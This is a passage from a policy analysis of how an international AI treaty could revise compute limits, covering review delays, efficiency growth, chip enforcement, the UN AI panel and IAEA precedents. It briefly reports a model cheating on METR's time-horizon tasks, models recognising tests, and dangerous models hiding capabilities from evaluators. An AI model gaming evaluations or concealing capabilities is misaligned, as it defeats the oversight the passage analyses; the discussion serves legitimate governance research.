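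Legislatures could also be consulted while a change is pending. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the president to notify its foreign relations committee of any proposed addition to the chemical schedules and to report on the likely effects on American industry. The committee therefore learns of a change while the government can still object to it. An AI treaty with a no-objection period could use the same arrangement, and an urgent limit could apply during the consultation.

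## Whether review can keep up with AI

When legislatures approve a range of limits in advance, a new limit within that range does not have to wait for ratification. But someone must still notice that the old limit has stopped working and report it, the parties or the agency must decide on a new limit, and that limit must take effect. Developers can keep training under the old limit until then, so one slow step is enough to delay the whole process.

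### How long each procedure takes

Without obstruction, the main procedures take roughly this long. The times for the Kigali Amendment are the actual ones, and the others mostly follow from each procedure's own time limits.

| | Noticing | Reporting | Deciding | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone assessment with an adjustment | Up to 3 years | Up to 1 year | 6 months | 6 months |
| Kigali Amendment | By 2009 | By 2009 | 7 years | 26 months or more |
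| Chemical weapons schedules | No set time | No set time | Up to 6 months | 6 months |
| Yearly UN panel report | Up to 1 year, including the report | As part of the same year | No decision follows | Nothing takes effect |
| Emergency change drafted by Scher and colleagues | Depends on testing | Immediate | Same day | Same day, for 30 days |

Under the ozone treaty's four-year cycle, evidence that just misses one report could take five years to change a limit, and evidence that appears at a random point in the cycle would take about three years on average. The first review was faster because governments started it early. It took 29 months from the creation of the panels to the new limits.

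Under the time limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a proposed change can take 360 days to become binding. The Executive Council has 90 days from the proposal's arrival, followed by 90 days for objections and 180 days before the change binds anyone. The Director-General's 60 days also start when the proposal arrives, so adding them separately gives an incorrect total of 420. The 360 days don't include the time before a proposal is made. In the Novichok case, the first proposal came more than seven months after the attack.

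The Kigali Amendment shows how long a change to the main text can take even when it succeeds. Hydrofluorocarbons had replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not harm the ozone layer, but some trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2009, scientists published projections that hydrofluorocarbons would make a large contribution to warming. The parties adopted the amendment on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019.

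The negotiators had fixed the 2019 date in advance, so slow ratification does not explain those last 26 months. The amendment had the 20 ratifications it needed by November 2017. Ratification mattered more for the largest economies, because an amendment binds only the states that accept it. China accepted this one in June 2021, India ratified in September 2021 and the United States in October 2022, six years after the vote. If an AI treaty depended on the United States and China, the old rule would effectively last until both had ratified the change.

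A government can also obstruct a review that has a time limit. Wasil and colleagues describe the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on export controls whose members meet every year to update their lists of weapons and sensitive technologies. That schedule is quicker than any in the ozone treaty, but the members decide by consensus, and Russia has used its position to impede updates since it invaded Ukraine. Other governments have had to impose new controls outside the arrangement.

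Of the procedures listed, only the emergency one could change a binding limit within days, though its first step could take months. The agency cannot test a model before it exists, but the draft lets it ask for checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, so it might notice a dangerous capability before training ends.

### What a delay costs

Suppose that training becomes $r$ times as efficient each year and that a limit $L$ stays unchanged for $d$ years. A run at the limit then achieves what

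$E = L \times r^{d}$

FLOP would have achieved at the start. For a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the result depends heavily on both $r$ and $d$:

| Delay | Efficiency grows threefold a year | Efficiency grows sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ |
| One year | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | $6 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Three years | $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{26}$ |
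| Five years | $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ | $7.8 \times 10^{27}$ |

Scher and colleagues set their limit slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, partly to leave a buffer for better methods. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. At the threefold rate, a legal training run would match that model after one year, and at the sixfold rate after little more than seven months. Either would happen well before the first three-yearly review conference.

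The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. Efficiency could therefore be growing anywhere between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. A three-year delay would then multiply the effective limit by about 6 at the slow end and by almost 150 at the fast end. The sixfold rate is slightly above that range and is used here to represent unusually quick progress.

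Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite the same study's estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A review scheduled around the average pace could miss a jump like this, and there might be few warning signs.

A treaty could slow the growth itself. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would make training more efficient, and lets developers use only approved techniques in any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP. If such rules cut the growth to 1.3-fold a year (an invented figure), a three-year delay would raise the effective limit only 2.2 times, and slow reviews would be tolerable. But the rules would ban part of computer science research, which their proposers call controversial and normally a bad idea. They also expect some progress to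 continue despite the ban. If a treaty left research alone, AI systems that took over more of it could push the rate well above sixfold a year.

Keeping the limit up to date creates a further problem for inspectors, because the size of chip cluster they must monitor shrinks at the same rate as the compute limit, as Scher and colleagues point out. Their draft starts at 16 H100s, which at the threefold yearly rate would fall to about five chips after a year and a single chip after two and a half years.

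In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined where enforcement would fail as the threshold dropped. They expect that inspectors could still monitor declared chips and track new ones, but could no longer find hidden facilities. A site with 10,000 H100s usually has cooling towers visible to satellites. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100 the whole facility fits inside a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if a dangerous run needs 100,000 chips today, 10,000 would be enough in about two years at the threefold annual rate. From then on, each timely reduction of the limit would make it harder for inspectors to enforce.

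### The numbers in existing proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals for international agreements. Four focus on verification and leave the limit unspecified. The others give a numerical limit. They include *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above |
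|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{22}$ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ FLOP | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP |

The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest, which at the threefold rate equals a little over six years of progress. If parties adopted the strictest threshold and did not revise it for six years, they would end up allowing roughly what the loosest one allows now.

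The drafters have worked much less on how to revise the limits than on setting the initial ones. Scher and colleagues do set out a full procedure for changing their limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues say who would revise the limit, but not by what vote or deadline. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that any such limit will have to fall over time, but their comparison covers technical enforcement and leaves the design of institutions to later work.

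*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also propose capping how fast a cluster may calculate, at $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ operations a second respectively. Such a cap can give a review more time. A cluster running at the lower speed would need more than three years to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP, and the parties could respond long before it finished. But like the limit on training, the cap becomes less effective as training needs less compute. If the same capability took a twenty-seventh of the compute three years later, the cluster could reach it in about six weeks.

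### Ways to shorten the delay

The mildest remedy is a special report between reviews. This can speed up noticing and reporting, but not the decision that follows. The report may also be slow, as the IPCC took almost three years to produce the one on 1.5 °C of warming that governments requested in Paris. An AI treaty would have to give its panel a deadline of perhaps sixty days and let it start work without a request.

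A treaty could also require an early meeting after certain findings. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arms, either side could call a special session of the commission that dealt with compliance, as Wasil and colleagues describe. The successor treaty, New START, had a similar commission. In January 2023 the United States reported that Russia had not met with it there since October 2021, so the right to call a meeting achieves little if the other side doesn't attend.

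For AI, the trigger could be a measurement by the agency instead of a request from a government. The parties might have to meet within thirty days whenever the agency found that efficiency had grown by a factor of $k$ since the last revision. Meetings would then come every

$t = \frac{\log k}{\log r}$

years. With $k = 3$, this means once a year at the threefold rate, every seven months at the sixfold rate, and about every 22 months at the slow end of Anson Ho's range. The schedule would follow the technology, and nobody would have to predict its speed when drafting the treaty. The delegates could still meet and decide nothing, however.

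A limit that tightens automatically deals with that possibility. Suppose the treaty divides the limit by three every year unless the parties vote to leave it unchanged, much as the original 1987 Montreal Protocol scheduled a cut in CFCs. If efficiency grows threefold a year, the limit holds capability steady without a meeting. If it grows sixfold, the effective limit still doubles each year, but after three years it has risen 8 times, compared with 216 times under a fixed limit. If it grows only 1.8-fold, the schedule is too strict, and after three years developers can do only about a fifth of what the treaty originally allowed. Developers and their governments would then have good reason to ask for a vote.

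The most thorough version builds the expiry date into the chips. In *Part III*, the last report in a series on such hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces internationally agreed rules, which expire after perhaps three months. A chip whose rules have expired locks down, or falls back on a stricter basic set, until its owner installs an update. A new limit would reach every chip in the system within that time, without each government having to write a regulation.

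Expiry gives a lot of power to anyone who can refuse to renew. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every member of a small group of major states or blocs must sign new rules, so any one of them could threaten to stop the whole industry by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a majority extend the current rules. The number of signatures needed for an extension is hard to choose. If one were enough, a government could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring two out of three would let two blocs make demands of the third by refusing to sign.

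An extension also lets the old limit survive a deadlock, which the expiry date was supposed to prevent. The stricter basic set would avoid this, since a failed negotiation would leave chips usable for ordinary purposes but not for frontier training. Aarne and Petrie think this set would be very difficult to build into early versions. Scher and colleagues estimate that security mechanisms of this general kind need two to five more years of development before they are good enough for suspicious governments.

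A threshold based on tested capability would not go out of date as training came to need less compute. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer one, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A test can show that a model exceeds the threshold only once the model exists, and by then someone may copy or steal it. The main advantage of a compute limit is that it applies before training starts. The two work reasonably well together, because a worrying result from a model trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP is a warning about runs of $10^{24}$, and the agency can lower the compute limit before anyone attempts more of them. This depends on tests that reveal what models can do, and some models already recognise when they are being tested.

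### What fast changes would cost

The faster a treaty reacts, the less evidence it has for each change. Over one month, growth is about 10 per cent at a threefold yearly rate and 16 per cent at a sixfold rate. Researchers who cannot tell whether the yearly rate is nearer twofold or fivefold are unlikely to detect such a difference, so monthly revisions would mostly reflect measurement errors. At the threefold rate, shortening the delay from three years to one cuts the growth in the effective limit from 27-fold to threefold, while shortening it further to one month reduces growth by less than another factor of three. Routine annual revisions, with an emergency power for sudden jumps, would therefore capture most of the benefit of faster revision.

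Companies also need time to comply. The Kigali Amendment gave developed countries until 2036 to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons to 15 per cent of an agreed baseline, and China until 2045 to reach 20 per cent. Manufacturers could plan new products around those dates. A company building a data centre for a training run that is legal now cannot plan this way if the limit may change before the centre opens. Lenders would charge more for the risk, and the company would lobby against every review.

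Some rules should not take effect immediately, because complying with them takes time. When the draft by Scher and colleagues first enters into force, governments have 120 days to find and declare chip clusters above the permitted size and move them into monitored facilities. If the agency later cut that size from 16 chips to five, many more owners would need similar time, but the emergency procedure applies the change immediately. A halt to new training runs is easier to obey at once because nobody has to move anything.

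There is little support in the record for the last objection, that governments will leave a treaty whose rules keep changing. Among the cases that Wasil and colleagues studied, the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 because it thought the terms too weak, and Russia suspended New START in 2023 over Western support for Ukraine. Neither country was reacting to a rule that changed too fast, and neither was Japan, which left the whaling convention after the moratorium had stayed the same for more than thirty years.

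## Whether an agency's findings on AI would be sound and trusted

A limit that an agency can lower at short notice, or that falls automatically every year, only works if someone has measured AI systems' capabilities roughly correctly. The governments bound by the limit must also believe the measurement, even if they are reluctant to. The ozone panels could rely on air samples and published chemistry, but an AI agency would have to get much of its evidence from competing companies in countries that distrust one another.

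### What an agency would need to see, and who has it

To judge whether a limit still works and whether developers are keeping to it, an agency would need several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What an agency could learn | Who holds it now |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to test questions | What a model does when asked | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Weights and internal activity | Signs of behaviour that the answers don't reveal | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
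| Training records | How much compute a run used, and how capability grew during it | The developer |
| Chip sales and usage logs | Where large runs could take place, and whether declared totals add up | Chip companies, cloud companies and data centre owners |

Private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The law requires some disclosures, but most of the test data that government experts see is what developers choose to share. The companies also design most of the safety tests for their own models and set the risk thresholds above which they hold a model back. If an agency worked from this material, its findings would reflect the companies' decisions about what to test for.

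Questioning a model has limits as a test. Researchers can also train a classifier, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and estimates, for example, whether the model is being honest. This requires access to the model's weights, and the panel notes that outsiders can therefore use the method on closed models only if developers give trusted evaluators deeper access.

Chips are easier to track from outside because so few companies make them. At several steps of the supply chain, a single firm has at least 80 per cent of the world market, as Nvidia does in chip design and TSMC does in advanced manufacturing. An agency could compare what these firms sold with what data centre owners declared. It would learn how much computing power a country had, but not what anyone did with it.

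The panel also reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, and China 15 per cent. If those two governments refused access, an agency could inspect only a tenth of that computing power.

### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is METR's usual measure, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model had cheated were counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes. METR did not consider the results robust.

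The method explains how the range became so wide. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that the model completes a task of length $t$ is

$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model still succeeds fairly often on the longest tasks, METR has to extend the curve beyond them to find $h$. Take $\beta = 0.6$, an invented value. A model that completes 45 per cent of 16-hour tasks then has a horizon of about 11 hours, and one that completes 85 per cent has a horizon of about 290. METR regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

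The two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of about 24, or 4.6 doublings. The UN panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months, so the scoring rule made as much difference as 18 to 32 months of progress.

Suppose a treaty lowered its compute threshold as soon as any model reached a time horizon of 100 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below the trigger if runs in which it tricked the scorer counted as failures, and far above it if they counted as successes. Both rules are defensible, because a model that tricks the scorer has not shown that it can do the work, but the trick may take skills that ought to worry the parties. Drafters could put the scoring rule in an annex before anyone knows the results. Otherwise each government will probably support the rule that produces the result it wants.

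Clean results have a different weakness. Suppose the parties think there is a probability $p$ that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would hide this from the testers with probability $q$. If a harmless model always passes, the probability that a model which passed is dangerous is

$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)}$

If the probability $p$ that a model is dangerous is 20 per cent before testing, and the share $q$ of dangerous models that can hide this from the test is one in ten, a pass lowers the probability to about 2 per cent. If $q$ is six in ten, a pass lowers it only to 13 per cent. $q$ is probably rising, because leading systems are getting better at recognising tests. If a model does something dangerous in a test, that is still good evidence that it can, provided the testers have ruled out an error of their own.

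### How much proof to ask for

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's warning, from the press release, that clear evidence may arrive too late. The panel leaves governments to work out the consequences. If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle keeps growing at the rate the panel cites, then by the time a year-long study confirms a danger, newer systems will handle tasks three to eight times as long as the systems it studied. A treaty that required proof before any action would therefore, in practice, regulate the previous year's models.

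The parties could require less certainty. The agency might only have to find it plausible that a class of models could help someone build a biological weapon, and a temporary limit would then apply while testing continued. The agency would report its estimates as a range, and the treaty would specify in advance which end to use. With METR's figures, parties who wanted to be cautious would choose the 270 hours.

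The objection to a low standard is that it produces false alarms, each of which makes the agency less credible. If an agency tested 50 harmless models a year and wrongly flagged one in twenty, it would raise at least one false alarm in 92 per cent of years. Having a second team repeat each worrying test could reduce the expected number from 2.5 a year to one every eight years if the two teams' mistakes were unrelated, but they would often be related because both teams would probably use similar tests. Still, a repeat test might take only days, and it seems a reasonable requirement for an agency with the power to stop other people's work.

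Reports of real incidents usefully supplement testing because they may reveal a model that behaves well only when tested. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both keep databases of AI incidents, and EU law will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious ones. Without a common definition of an incident, a country that reports honestly looks more dangerous than one that doesn't. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared way of reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

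### Who could supply findings now

A new agency could build on existing assessments, of which the *International AI Safety Report* is the most established. About 100 experts wrote its first full edition, published in January 2025, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The report summarises published research on general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations. A review body could use it to learn what researchers agree on, but its writers have no right to enter laboratories. Because Bengio helps lead both this report and the UN panel, and both draw on much of the same literature, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

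Government institutes do test models, and several belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which nine countries and the EU launched under an earlier name in 2024. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes linking the institutes with the UN panel to define what to measure and how. The link would give the panel access to people who have tested models themselves. But China was not among the network's founders, and Chinese officials might reasonably doubt results from institutes that answer to the United States and its allies.

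The companies have offered a third source of information. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes an external auditor. Evaluators inside a company could see training records and unreleased models, which neither the UN panel nor the safety report's writers can demand.

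These promises are weaker than a treaty right because the companies can withdraw them. An evaluator that depends on the company for access, and perhaps for payment, also has a reason to soften its criticism. A treaty could fix much of this by requiring companies to grant access, letting the agency choose the evaluators, and having the evaluators send their reports to the agency and the company at the same time. Altman and Amodei might not object in principle. At the Security Council, Altman called for international standards for measuring capabilities, and Amodei wanted systems that let states evaluate frontier models.

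### Choosing the experts and approving the text

Governments will ask who wrote a finding before they ask how it was reached. United Nations University (2025) argues in a policy brief that scientific assessment stays credible when it is separate from regulation. That leaves open how much control governments should have over the assessment itself, a question that designers of expert panels have answered in very different ways.

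*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written at Oxford during the negotiations over the UN panel, would involve governments in both choosing the experts and reviewing their report. A council of 40 states would approve a committee of 15 to 20 experts, who could not work for a government or a company, or earn significant consulting fees from one. The experts would write the report, and their text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. Any council member that disagreed with a passage could add a footnote.

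| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | Morse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | A bureau elected by governments, mostly from government nominations | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | A council of 40 states, from a list drawn up by the UN |
| Who can change the text | Any government, for the summaries, if the others and the authors agree | Only the panel | Two-thirds of the council |
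| What a dissenter can do | Hold out for different wording | Criticise the report afterwards | Add a footnote |

If all 40 states voted, 27 would have to agree to rewrite a sentence. A government could record its disagreement with an awkward finding against it but would struggle to remove it. The weak point is the last step, when the council also has to approve the whole report, by two-thirds if it cannot reach consensus. Fourteen governments could therefore hold up a report that they had failed to amend. A rule that the experts' text is published after sixty days, whatever the council decides, would close this gap.

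The UN put more distance between its AI panel and governments. In Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a former negotiator for the developing countries recalls that his bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran, which richer countries fiercely opposed. One draft proposed an independent committee to help select the panel's members, but the next dropped it. Global Partners Digital complained about this at the time in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025).

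Oweke worries most that the founding resolution does not say how the panel should set its own rules. In the IPCC, a plenary of governments decides how authors handle conflicts of interest and disagreements, but the UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work this out themselves. He also notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Their knowledge is hard to replace, for the same reasons as on the ozone panels, but a government that dislikes a finding will point first to their employers to challenge it.

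According to the panel's disclaimer, members express "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the preliminary report, and none has to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't tell who disagreed with what. This is tolerable in a general survey, but if a finding could lower a compute threshold, delegates would want to know whether the experts split 39 to 1 or 21 to 19.

### What governments changed in the climate summaries

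Governments approve the text of the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared successive drafts and found that government review generally made the summaries longer. That fits poorly with the popular view that diplomats cross out whatever they dislike, although a longer text is not necessarily clearer.

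Governments do sometimes make serious cuts to the summaries they approve. At the IPCC's approval session in Berlin in April 2014, they removed figures that grouped countries by income from the summary on cutting emissions. The economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) that nearly three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject was cut. The full report kept the underlying material, but the summary is the part that busy ministers read.

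The cuts in Berlin removed passages that might have helped one group of countries argue against another in the coming treaty talks. Findings for an AI treaty could often be used in the same way. An agency might report that one country's models had failed a safety test, or that training had become cheaper mainly because of one company's methods. If countries had to approve the report line by line and by consensus, the country concerned would have a say over the sentence about itself.

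Approval gives governments some ownership of the result, but the later quarrel over "welcoming" the 1.5 °C report suggests that this may not last long.

### The vote on the UN panel

The 2025 resolution that created the UN panel passed by consensus, but the appointment of its members went to a vote. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the General Assembly appointed the 40 experts by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

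According to AP (2026), the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, argued that the panel went well beyond the UN's role and expertise. She said the United States would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and she complained about the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. Two American and two Chinese experts sit on it.

Other governments had narrower concerns. Ukraine objected to the Russian member over what it called his close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour but urged the panel to publish rules on how it handles evidence and disagreement. Such rules would at least let a government dispute the panel's methods instead of its members.

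American opposition has since widened. At the Security Council in September, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice. A government with this position might accept findings from national institutes, but it is very unlikely to accept an international agency whose findings change the law.

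China supported the panel in February and asked it to make capacity-building a core issue. In the summer its ambassador, Fu Cong, presented the UN as the place to settle major questions about AI governance, according to China Daily (2026). In September he called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, and criticised countries that use their technological lead to dominate others. In none of these statements, as reported, did China offer foreign inspectors access to its models. Supporting a panel that reads published papers commits a government to little, so China's vote is weak evidence about how it would treat an agency with a right of entry.

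In late November a further vote divided the panel's supporters. Russia proposed a resolution on supporting the panel and the Global Dialogue, and an Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) and Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) give 42.) China, India and Brazil voted for it. The EU, Britain and Japan, which had welcomed or supported the panel, voted against it. The EU argued that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun. The full Assembly is due to vote in December. The panel's scientists did nothing to cause this dispute, but they will find it harder to persuade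 both blocs if countries vote on the panel along bloc lines.

### Iraq in 2003

An agency can be right and still have no effect on the governments that matter. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. His inspectors had examined the aluminium tubes that American officials thought were for enriching uranium and judged that use unlikely. Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, was less definite and asked for some months to finish.

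Nine days later the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the Agency had a record of missing what Iraq was doing. His second point was fair, given what the inspectors had overlooked before 1991. The invasion began on 20 March. An American-led survey group searched the country for more than a year and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

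The Agency's finding could not compel anyone. The United States and Britain trusted their own intelligence more and did not need the inspectors' agreement to act. The reports strengthened the governments that opposed the war, and the United States and Britain abandoned their attempt at a further resolution authorising force. So the finding affected international support for the war but did not prevent it.

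The case also shows how hard it is to convince people that something is absent. ElBaradei could only say that his inspectors had looked and found nothing, and a sceptic could answer that they had looked in the wrong places. An AI agency that reported no secret training runs would face the same objection, and the objection would be stronger because a cluster of chips is easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

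### Iran in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. The finding was based on questions about undeclared nuclear material that had gone unanswered for years. Israel began bombing Iran the next morning, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, and the last inspectors left in early July.

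Iranian officials said the Agency had prepared the way for the attack. The order of events fits this account, but most of the other evidence does not. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered the operation in November 2024 and originally planned it for April. An air campaign on that scale takes months to prepare. President Trump's sixty-day deadline for a nuclear deal had also just passed. The Board's resolution called for a diplomatic solution and did not refer Iran to the Security Council. The finding may have made the strikes easier to defend in public, and perhaps influenced the choice of day, but Israel would very probably have attacked without it.

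The loss of cooperation also had more than one cause. Iran immediately responded to the Board, on 12 June, by announcing a new enrichment site. It suspended cooperation only after the bombing, and the new law made any return of inspectors depend on the security of its nuclear sites and scientists. The strikes therefore look like the main cause, although Iranian politicians also expressed anger at the Agency.

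Whatever the cause, the Agency could no longer verify where Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was, which it had estimated at about 440 kilograms on the eve of the war. An AI agency that depended on a country's permission could likewise lose access to information about that country's models just when the other parties most needed it. It would be better off with some evidence that the country could not block, such as sales records from foreign chip suppliers.

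### Checking a finding without seeing the secrets

Governments that remember the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war will want to check a finding for themselves, and companies will refuse to show their methods to rivals. Older agencies have partly met both concerns. When the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) investigated the Salisbury poisoning, it published a short summary that did not name the chemical and gave the full report to the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also has samples from a suspected attack analysed by at least two laboratories in different countries, so no government has to rely on a single country's chemists.

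An AI agency could report at two levels in the same way. It might tell the public that a model had exceeded a limit, and tell the review body by how much and how the agency knew. But a review body of 190 governments would not keep a training method secret for long, so the most sensitive details would have to stay with the inspectors, and the parties would need some other reason to believe the inspectors.

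Developers could provide evidence that inspectors can check without being able to read it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes one such method. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model and records a hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal its contents. Inspectors later pick stretches of the run at random and repeat them from the saved copies. If the results match, the developer trained the model as declared.

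If a developer has falsified a fraction $f$ of the stretches and the inspectors repeat $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

$1 - (1-f)^k$

Repeating 60 stretches of a run gives the agency about a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer who falsified 5 per cent of the run. If the developer falsified only 1 per cent, the chance falls to 45 per cent. For a run of a thousand stretches, the check takes about 6 per cent of the original computing. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so the repeated results will not match the originals exactly, and the agency must also decide how large a difference to tolerate.

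The inspectors could repeat the stretches inside the developer's own data centre, on a sealed machine that reports only whether they matched. Both sides would then have to trust the machine. The United States, Russia and the IAEA faced this problem between 1996 and 2002, when they worked on instruments that would show only a red or green light to confirm whether weapons plutonium was present. The plutonium's owner feared that the device would leak secrets, and the inspectors feared that the owner had rigged it. Prototypes were built but never put into regular use.

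Capability tests pose the opposite problem, because the agency is the one with the secret. If it publishes its questions, developers can train on them, so evaluators increasingly keep their test data private. But a government whose company fails a secret test will suspect that the questions were unfair. The agency could let experts from several countries, including rivals, write and inspect the questions in confidence, and publish each set once it is no longer in use. Anyone could then check old results, though only after the limit had changed.

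Governments will also have secret evidence to contribute. In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA copies of documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The IAEA compared them with other records, and ElBaradei told the Security Council in March that they were not authentic. An intelligence service that suspects a hidden AI data centre could pass its evidence to the AI agency in confidence, and the agency could test it before any government acted. The agency could not force the accuser to accept its finding, just as the IAEA could not force the United States to in 2003.
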